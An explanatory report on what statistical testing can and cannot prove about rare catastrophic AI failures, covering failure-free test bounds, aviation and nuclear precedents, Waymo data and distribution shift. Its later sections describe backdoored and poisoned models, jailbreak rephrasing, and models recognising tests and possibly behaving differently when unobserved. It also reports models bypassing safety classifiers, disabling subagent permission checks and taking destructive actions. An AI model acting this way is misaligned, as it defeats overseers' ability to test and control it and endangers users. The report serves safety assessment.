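# What statistical guarantees would need to bound catastrophic AI behavior

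## What a statistical guarantee says and what makes a failure catastrophic

A statistical guarantee for an AI system is a statement that the system fails no more often than a given rate, at a stated level of confidence and under stated assumptions. Engineers in older fields already work to numerical targets like this. In aviation, for example, a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of operation. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose doing the same for AI. They observe that the European Union's AI Act and comparable frameworks call for evidence of safety before deployment, but none specifies what failure rate is acceptable or how to check it.

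The task is hardest when the failure is a catastrophe, meaning that nobody can undo the harm and learning from it comes too late. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic behavior somewhat differently, as behavior that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. Under this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic, even though a death cannot be undone. Because the two definitions cover slightly different events, a guarantee has to state which events it covers.

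### Loss, risk and failure rate

Suppose a company tests an AI assistant before release by scoring its answers to 10,000 sampled requests. After release, people use the assistant a billion times a day. This volume is realistic. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, and according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI has since passed a billion users.

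The score for one answer is the loss, a number for how bad the outcome is. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so if 20 of the 10,000 answers are failures, the average loss in the sample is 0.002. The company wants to know the average loss over all the requests the assistant could meet, weighted by how likely each one is. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) calls this average the risk and notes that nobody can compute it directly, because it depends on an unknown probability distribution. When the loss is always 0 or 1, the risk is the failure rate, which is the probability that one use, drawn from a stated distribution, ends in the failure in question.

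A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, connects the sample to the risk. It applies when the test requests are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every request comes from the same distribution and none influences another. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample of n requests, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

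Here δ is the confidence parameter, the allowed probability that the guarantee is false. With δ at 1% and n at 10,000, the square root is about 1.5 percentage points. The testers who saw 20 failures can therefore state, with 99% confidence, that the assistant fails on at most 1.7% of requests. Other formulas give tighter bounds for small failure rates, but even with these, the number of failure-free tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure.

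### The five pieces of a guarantee

The testers' statement has five parts: an event, a quantity, a population, a confidence level and a set of assumptions. Changing any of them changes what the company can claim.

The event is whatever the scoring rule counts as a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers try to draw the harm out, the scoring rule, the attacker they have in mind, and how they sample. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers will produce a higher rate for the same assistant, and a harm that the judge cannot recognize will not be counted.

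The quantity can be a rate, an average or a total. The figure of 1.7% is a rate per request, and aviation's 10⁻⁹ is a rate per hour. An average loss also accounts for how severe each failure is. A total covers the whole period of use, such as the probability that the assistant fails at least once before the company retires it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this probability the aggregate risk. They compute it by multiplying together the probabilities that each use goes well and subtracting the product from one.

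The population is the mix of situations from which the sample is drawn. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the running example. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's reply, and has the candidate model write a new one. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The measured rates are for that traffic, and OpenAI warns that a new tool or a world event can change what people ask. In Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority must set the operating domain and the acceptable failure probability before testing begins.

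In a statistical guarantee, δ is the chance that the testers happened to draw an unusually favorable sample. A confidence of 99% means that δ is 1%, not that the assistant behaved well 99% of the time. A regulator who certifies 1,000 systems at that confidence should be prepared for as many as ten false certificates. For those ten systems, the formula doesn't limit how far the true failure rate can exceed the certified one.

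The assumptions are the conditions the arithmetic requires: i.i.d. sampling, a working scoring rule, and a system that stays the same between the test and its use. Kaur lists three requirements for inferring anything about deployment from a safety test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent deployment inputs, and good performance must extend beyond the particular test items, so that a system can't pass merely because it has learned to pass the test. A bigger sample helps only with the first requirement.

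### When the same data also chose the system

Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a system that was fixed before anyone looked at the sample, a condition developers easily violate. If the company tries many versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 requests and keeps the one with the fewest failures, part of that version's score is due to luck, and the simple formula no longer applies. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026), a paper on how far measured accuracy can be trusted, gives the same warning about its own use of the formula. Wherever one sample was used both to fit a classifier and to evaluate it, the paper treats the result as a diagnostic to be checked by experiment.

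A generalization bound fixes this by holding for every candidate at once, including whichever one the data favored. For a finite number M of candidates, Alquier shows that replacing ln(1/δ) in the formula with ln(M/δ) is enough. The margin grows only modestly at first. Choosing among 1,000 versions raises it from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points in the running example.

Training, however, selects from a far larger set than that, often an infinite one, so theorists need another measure of how rich the set is. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives a classical bound of this kind for linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models in use. With 100 input features, 10,000 examples and a δ of 1%, the margin is about 72 percentage points. The bound is deliberately conservative, and much tighter ones exist. But the certificate Alquier offers as typical, an error of at most 0.12 with probability 0.99,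 is nearly useless for bounding catastrophes, even though it is informative about an image classifier.

A simpler solution is to test the finished assistant on requests that played no part in building or choosing it. The original formula then applies again, until the developers use the failures to modify the assistant and retest it on the same requests.

### How a low average permits a certain disaster

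Suppose the assistant meets the aviation figure of one failure in a billion uses. At a billion uses a day, it would fail once a day on average. If uses are independent, the probability of at least one failure is 63% on the first day and 99.9% by the end of the first week. To keep the probability of any failure over ten years below 1%, the rate would have to be under about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per use. These failures can occur without any change in the kinds of requests. Jones and colleagues therefore separate the effect of scale from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. An evaluation typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model can face billions a day drawn from the same distribution.

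Averages also hide severity. An assistant that costs its user a dollar once in a thousand uses has the same average loss, a tenth of a cent per use, as one that causes a million-dollar loss once in a billion uses. In a week of seven billion uses, the first costs about seven million users a dollar each, a nuisance that the company can refund, while the second almost certainly causes at least one million-dollar loss. If the large loss is a death or a released pathogen, the company cannot refund it, and the average is the wrong measure.

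Tests also bound the average loss only loosely. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With a worst case of a million dollars, 10,000 tests and a δ of 1%, the margin is about $15,000 per use, roughly fifteen million times the average loss.

### Four features that break a guarantee

Catastrophic failures can be rare, irreversible, adversarially triggered or deployment-specific. Each feature mainly weakens a different part of the guarantee, and one failure may have several of them.

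Some unwanted behavior is rare but still common enough to catch. In internal use of its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or launching subagents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. At a billion uses a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly 100,000 cases daily. Tests can miss rarer behavior. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and notes that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a run of a million. A million tests without a failure would justify only about 10% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten million. At exactly that rate, an assistant used a billion times a day would fail about a hundred times daily.

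A failure can be catastrophic because it is irreversible, as when an assistant with access to a company's files deletes the only copy of a database. This is plausible, since Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. Much of learning theory bounds regret, which is how much worse a learner does than a reference policy while it is learning, but this is the wrong quantity to bound when mistakes are irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and in effect try every possible behavior. The paper instead scores each round by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and multiplies these chances across rounds, whereas the usual theory adds up the scores. A learner with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe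 in each of 1,000 rounds has an excellent average but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

**Adversarially triggered.** Someone who wants instructions for making chlorine gas will keep trying after a refusal. A phrasing that works once in 100,000 tries has about a 1% chance of succeeding in 1,000 tests, but is almost certain to succeed at least once in a million attempts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes the same pattern for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Real attackers do better than they would by repeating the same prompt, because they learn from each refusal and share what works. Levy and Perl cite an experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes of syntax moved leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent, and an attacker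 can choose the syntax that works. An attacker's requests also violate the assumption of i.i.d. sampling, since each new request depends on the answers to earlier ones. Levy and Perl therefore exclude malicious attacks from their certificate.

A catastrophic failure can be **deployment-specific**. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training but not at deployment, the training examples fit "saferous" exactly as well as they fit "safe". The tests sample the wrong population, because they all come from cases where the two words agree.

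One such condition could be whether the system is being tested. When OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use, the model labeled almost 100% of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. A system that can recognize tests this well could behave differently in them, though this result does not show that GPT-5.2 does. Replayed conversations are much harder to distinguish from real use, and GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1% of them as evaluations. Realistic testing cannot reproduce some other conditions. Alignment Research Center gives the example of a system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day. Testers who cannot solve the puzzle cannot write that input, however many requests they sample.

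## How much failure-free testing a low failure rate requires

Even the best possible test result, a run with no failures, doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero.

### The clean-run bound

Suppose an assistant fails on a fraction p of requests, and the testers draw n i.i.d. requests. Each request goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers then ask which failure rate would make a clean run as unlikely as δ, the confidence parameter:

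(1 − p)ⁿ = δ

For small p, the solution is very nearly

p = ln(1/δ) / n

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would have had a probability below δ. Testers who see one can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that the rate is no higher. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 3,000 clean tests bound the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. At 99% confidence, it is about 4.6, so the same bound takes about 4,600 tests. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same multiples for industrial safety software. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, whereas each tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many.

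After 10,000 clean tests, at 99% confidence, this bound allows a failure rate of only 0.046%, compared with 1.5% under Hoeffding's inequality.

A system must fail much less often than the bound allows to have a good chance of passing the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true rate must be about 1 in 28,000. If one failure occurs, the testers need about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

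No formula can improve much on the clean-run bound if the testers treat the system as a black box and assume only that the trials are i.i.d. If a rule let them claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 after 3,000 clean tests, it would wrongly certify a system that fails slightly more often than that about 74% of the time. A rule with 95% confidence may make this error at most 5% of the time, and the clean-run bound is the lowest rate testers can claim within that limit. Claiming a lower rate requires information beyond the pass/fail results, such as knowledge of the system's internal structure or a way to find the inputs most likely to cause failures.

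Suppose the developer of a heavily used system wants the expected number of catastrophic failures to stay below 0.01 over 10¹² uses, which is less than three years of service at a billion uses a day. The failure rate must then be below 10⁻¹⁴, and showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ tests without a failure. That is 300 tests for every use, and the ratio is the same for any number of uses.

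### Butler and Finelli's test durations

Aviation engineers met this problem when computers took over flight controls. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Running several copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure:

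| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these durations are optimistic, because a single failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate. Bounding the rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long without a failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli expected equipment costs to limit most test programs to ten copies or fewer.

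Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could save time by using the record of earlier bugs. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rate as developers find and fix bugs, then extrapolates the curve to the finished program. In one experiment they analyzed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cuts the rate by about three quarters. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target, and the curve reaches that level after 23 fixes.

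But the developers have to find the 23rd bug before they can fix it. The curve predicts that this bug will cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so it would take 340,000 years on average to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. So the model saves too little time even if its curve is exactly right.

There are also reasons to doubt the curve. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) notes that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that earlier data put no limit on how much harm the new fault might do. A cautious assessor would treat the repaired program as new and count only failure-free operation since the last fix. The paper also cites records from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years. Testing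 finds the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning for hardware that wears out, but not for design mistakes, since different programmers can make the same ones. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Showing that shared failures are rare enough requires as much testing as showing directly that a single program meets the target failure rate.

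### What prior knowledge can contribute

The calculations so far use only test results. A Bayesian calculation also uses a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates that represents what the assessor believed before testing. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this approach in 1993 to study how much confidence failure-free operation justifies. As Littlewood summarizes their result, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure.

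This follows from a prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of running a further t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when the two periods are equal. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of getting through the next million is only about 0.1%.

A more favorable prior gives more confidence in a low failure rate, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior. Suppose an assessor starts with a prior equivalent to a million hours of failure-free operation. A thousand-hour test without failures raises that to 1,001,000 hours. This changes the result so little that anyone who doubted the prior has nearly as much reason to doubt the conclusion.

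Prior knowledge helps most when it gives good reason to think the system may have no dangerous fault. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a program is perfect and a 50% chance that it fails once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that it is perfect rises to 95%. If the alternative is instead a program that fails once in a billion uses, the same tests leave the probability at about 50%, because either program would almost certainly pass them.

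Littlewood applies this idea to the safety system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which has a primary system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Engineers might be able to prove that the backup is very probably perfect, though nobody would believe that the primary is. If the primary fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that the whole system fails on a given demand is at most one in a million. This requires the backup's imperfection to be independent of the primary's failures, which Littlewood considers much more plausible than independence between the failures of two imperfect programs. Direct testing would need 4.6 million demands without a failure to support the same claim at 99% confidence.

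In practice, engineers accepted more modest claims. The Sizewell primary system was originally required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, but experts who reviewed the development process, the tests and an analysis of the code agreed that the evidence supported only 10⁻³. After licensing, engineers ran the 46,000 demands needed to test the 10⁻⁴ requirement.

### Systems that testers can run faster than users do

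Butler and Finelli's pessimism applies to systems like flight computers, which handle inputs continuously and whose testing is hard to speed up. By their own figures, a system that receives inputs rarely needs much less testing time if each test is quick. They keep the same target for a 10-hour mission and assume that each test takes a tenth of a second. Testing then takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 31.7 years for one that receives an input an hour, 1.32 years for an input a day, and 16 days for an input a month.

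They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. They also set such systems aside as outside their subject, real-time software. Many AI models do fit the favorable case, however. A developer can run thousands of identical copies of a model at once, without building thousands of aircraft computers. The table gives the time needed for a clean run at 95% confidence, at two rates of testing:

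| Failure rate per use | Clean tests needed | At 10 million tests a day | At 1 billion tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 300 days | 3 days |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 820 years | 8 years |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 300 trillion | 82,000 years | 820 years |

Testing can thus readily establish a rate as low as one in a million for short exchanges. OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations was already near the scale required. If a type of failure never appeared in an independent sample of that size, its rate would be below about 2.3 in a million. A large developer could establish a rate of one in a billion by using a small part of its computing capacity for testing over a year. A rate of 10⁻¹² would take the full capacity of a service with a billion uses a day for eight years, probably longer than the model would stay in use, and a rate of 10⁻¹⁴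 is not feasible to establish this way.

Longer tasks make testing at this scale harder. If each test is an hour of autonomous work, ten million tests a day require more than 400,000 copies of the AI system running around the clock. Each task also needs a realistic environment in which a destructive action does no real damage.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require the testers to detect every failure. An automated judge that catches half of them doubles the number of tests needed. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would produce 300,000 false alarms in three billion tests, and people would have to check them before anyone could call the run failure-free. The tests must be independent too, so a billion near-copies of one request would not count as a billion trials.

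Parallel testing helps most when the system will be used relatively few times. A model that will make a million decisions needs 300 million clean tests to show that its expected number of failures is below 0.01. At ten million tests a day, this takes a month. For a mass-market assistant, running 300 tests per use would take far more computing power than serving customers.

### Driverless cars as a worked case

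Driverless cars are a rare case where such an estimate can be compared with a long operating record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the bound for failure-free trials to road deaths, treating each mile as one trial. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

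Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports having driven almost exactly the smaller distance, 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its analysis of more than 270 million of those miles found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That is about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. With 185 crashes, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives the crash rate to within about 14%, so chance can't explain a difference this large.

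The evidence on deaths is much weaker because deaths are much rarer. The 275 million miles suffice only if nobody dies, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. The calculation also assumes that the cars and their use stay the same, as Strigini notes in remarks quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Under Littlewood's rule, the count would restart from zero whenever the software changed. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, one version would have to stay in service for more than 16 months to reach 275 million.

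A fleet-wide average can also hide poor performance in one place. In a separate study of about 50 million driverless miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. But according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin, one of the four cities studied.

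In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

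The 82% figure could not have revealed this problem because it is based on injury crashes, which don't include a car driving into a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo's comparison through December 2025 also used human crash rates for surface streets, not freeways. Even a record of every wrong entry might include too few closures to be informative. If one mile in 100,000 ran through a freeway construction closure, 270 million miles would include only 2,700 such miles. No failures in those miles would bound the failure rate there at about 1 in 900 per mile.

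## Why test results may not hold in deployment

Every bound so far applies to the test distribution, which is the mix of situations that testers sample. That mix may differ from the deployment distribution, the mix of situations in which the company's customers rely on the system.

### The inequality that carries a bound across

Let p(x) be the probability of a situation x in testing and q(x) its probability in deployment. The density ratio q(x)/p(x) is how many times more likely the situation is in deployment than in testing. If this ratio is at most W in every situation where the system fails, then, summing over those situations,

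deployment failure rate = Σ q(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) ≤ W × Σ p(x) = W × test failure rate

Suppose tax questions make up one in 1,000 of the requests used to test an assistant, but one in 10 of the requests it receives in the week before a filing deadline. If the tax questions themselves don't change, W is 100. Three million clean tests bound the test failure rate at one in a million with 95% confidence, so they bound the failure rate in that week at only one in 10,000. Bounding that week's rate at one in a million would take 300 million clean tests.

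The inequality assumes that the system responds in the same way, or with the same probabilities, whenever the same situation occurs. A situation must therefore include everything that can affect the response, such as the date, the available tools and the earlier conversation. Testers don't know where the failures are, and the failures may all lie where the ratio is highest, so in practice testers have to bound the ratio over all situations. If deployment includes a failing situation that had no chance of appearing in the tests, W is infinite and a clean run provides no bound.

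### Attackers and hidden triggers

The failure rate in ordinary use is an average over users' requests. An attacker looks for the request with the highest failure probability and sends that one, so the failure rate under attack is the maximum instead of the average.

Suppose every request to a payment system carries a random 40-bit reference number, and exactly one number triggers misbehavior. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible numbers, so a random test has about a 1 in 10¹² chance of including the trigger. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time, which makes W about 10¹². A billion clean tests bound the test failure rate at three in a billion, but multiplying by W gives a bound in the thousands, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Testers would need about 3.3 trillion random tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. At a billion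 tests a day, that would take nine years. For a 64-bit trigger, the length of eight ordinary text characters, it would take 150 million years.

A red team attacks a system before release to find its failures. This helps to the extent that the team's search resembles a real attacker's. But the Alignment Research Center points out that users may try inputs the red team never considered, or search with more resources.

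Whoever trains the system can also deliberately plant a trigger, known as a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can't be found by any feasible test, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to build a model for approving loans, and the firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

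One way to build a backdoor into a model uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A loan-approval model with this backdoor approves any application whose details have been altered to contain a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from a version without the backdoor. Seeing applications that used the backdoor doesn't help the tester create another one that does.

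Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who inspects the model's weights and training data. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Detecting this would require efficiently solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and doesn't extend to large language models. In both constructions, the inputs that activate the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, but the key holder can turn any input into one of them, so W is enormous by design.

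An attacker who can only poison the training data, by adding examples with chosen labels, has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct any trigger rule planted this way. The training procedure learned the rule from labeled examples, so a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, both the attack and the reconstruction worked when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and neither did better than chance when recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

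However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide them, and that an attacker can make triggers rare or obscure. The theorem is therefore more useful to investigators after an incident than to testers who have never seen the trigger.

Checking the training data can also fail to reveal a behavior that a model will learn from it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a model that always answered in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a copy of the original model, which did not always answer in German, on 5,000 of these lists. The lists contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for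 none of the others. Training longer on only the lists written for Michael had no such effect, and using twenty times as many of them raised the rate to at most 4%.

The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model learns to associate the German mainly with the task and doesn't show it in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, so adding them would lead the model to associate the German with the name instead. The effect also appeared with a harmful trait, in an experiment where the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but didn't change the rate under a normal instruction.

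A company could therefore train a model on the suspicious file alone, test that model, and declare the file harmless. Random tests of the final model might miss the problem too. If one test prompt in 10,000 mentioned Michael, the model would answer in German about 0.007% of the time on average. But it would do so 72% of the time for someone who signs every message "Michael", even with no attacker.

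### Systems that change the situations they meet

The calculation so far assumes a fixed deployment distribution, but a system's own behavior can change it. Suppose a bank tests a lending model on past applicants, 1% of whom had recently opened a savings account. The model favors applicants with new accounts, applicants find out, and soon half of them have one. W is 50 for applicants with new accounts, and nobody could have sampled the new mix before the bank started using the model. Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. They treat the data distribution as a function of the model, so the relevant risk is the average loss on the data that results from using the model. If the bank retrains the model on the new applicants, the mix may change again.

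The effect can compound within a single task. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell analyzed imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a driving system trained this way errs with probability ε per step when tested in situations the human driver reached. At that rate, it would make about εT errors over T steps. But an error can take the car somewhere the human never drove, where the system has no example of how to recover. It may then err at every remaining step, up to T of them, so the bound on the expected number of errors grows as εT² instead of εT.

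With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 100 steps, εT is 0.01 and εT² is 1. In this simple example, when an error occurs, the first one comes halfway through on average, so the expected cost is about 0.5, still fifty times the test estimate. Tests in which the system drives whole routes by itself would reveal the difference, because they would include the places its own errors lead to.

Tests must also run long enough to reach situations that an AI's own actions create over time. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained simple agents to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased them and shields protected them. Monsters were almost always present in 25-step training runs, so it made sense to collect shields. In 200-step runs, an agent trained this way often destroyed all the monsters, a situation it had rarely met in training, and kept collecting shields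 at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step runs had met such situations and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step runs.

In their other grid, this can become irreversible. An agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was clumsy, the forest stayed nearly full and chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most of its environments, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers made it impossible for an empty forest to regrow, the agent still cut down the last trees and could not recover. Measurements taken while the agent was clumsy would have included almost no empty forests.

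A small change to a system can make a long sequence of harmful actions much more likely, because its effects multiply across the actions. If an update makes an agent 10% more likely to choose each of the 100 actions in a harmful sequence, the whole sequence becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times more likely. Some methods limit this increase by keeping the agent close to a trusted policy.

### Conditions that hold only during testing

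Even if nobody attacks a system and it doesn't change its environment, its good behavior can depend on a condition that every test happens to satisfy. The "saferous" example showed that training data can't distinguish safe behavior from behavior that is safe only under such a condition. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* uses a counting argument to explain why more data of the same kind doesn't help.

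Suppose a system can respond safely or dangerously in each of n situations, and testers have checked m of them. The results are consistent with 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ possible patterns of behavior. For any given untested situation, the system responds dangerously in exactly half of these patterns.

The odds of safe behavior in a new situation need not be even, but any confidence about untested situations comes from favoring some patterns over others before seeing the results. Clean tests can't make "safe" more likely relative to "saferous", because both patterns predict every test result equally well.

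The paper proposes favoring patterns that a short computer program can produce, given all the information already available. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so if the condition in "saferous" takes 20 bits to describe, "safe" starts out about a million times as plausible. This is less reassuring for dangerous conditions that are simple to describe. A condition that the system already keeps track of, such as whether somebody is testing it, could take far fewer bits to add. According to the paper, most jailbreaks can be seen as introducing a condition of this kind.

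In an early demonstration, Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, the agent learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed and was penalized repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. The reward had been correct throughout training, but "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in order" had always produced the same behavior. The agent did worse than if it had broken down, because it navigated skillfully through the wrong sequence, while an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored about zero.

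### How well models recognize tests

If a model can tell tests from real use, its behavior may depend on whether it is being tested. The usual measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured scores of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model works as an agent.

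Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 newer models and 746 records of conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Three companies had several models in the study, and at each one the newest model scored highest. Today's leading models are newer than any in the study.

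These figures measure what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. This limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The real-use records came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic.

The study also points to a problem with OpenAI's replay method. Conversations carry traces of the model that took part in them, and these traces explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real-use records seemed. Regenerating the last few messages with another model didn't remove the effect. Replaying conversations from a related model should reduce this problem, and GPT-5.2 did label replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones.

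Besides asking a model whether it is being tested, researchers can check its internal activity and its written answers for signs of recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines six models whose weights are public. A simple linear classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity, with a score above 0.7 for every model at its best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts gave no sign that the model suspected a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

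There is evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested, and its safety-related behavior changed as a result. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test. In the security incidents of 2026, models that believed they were in a simulation broke into real systems. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

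Suppose a model misbehaves only when it is confident that a situation is real, and it reaches that confidence in half of real situations but in only one of every 10,000 tests. Misbehavior would then be 5,000 times more common in deployment than in testing. An AUROC of 0.89 can't rule this out, because it averages over all the tests, whereas W depends on the few that look most real. The Alignment Research Center argues that even a very accurate deceptive system would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally. W would then be finite, but it could still be in the billions.

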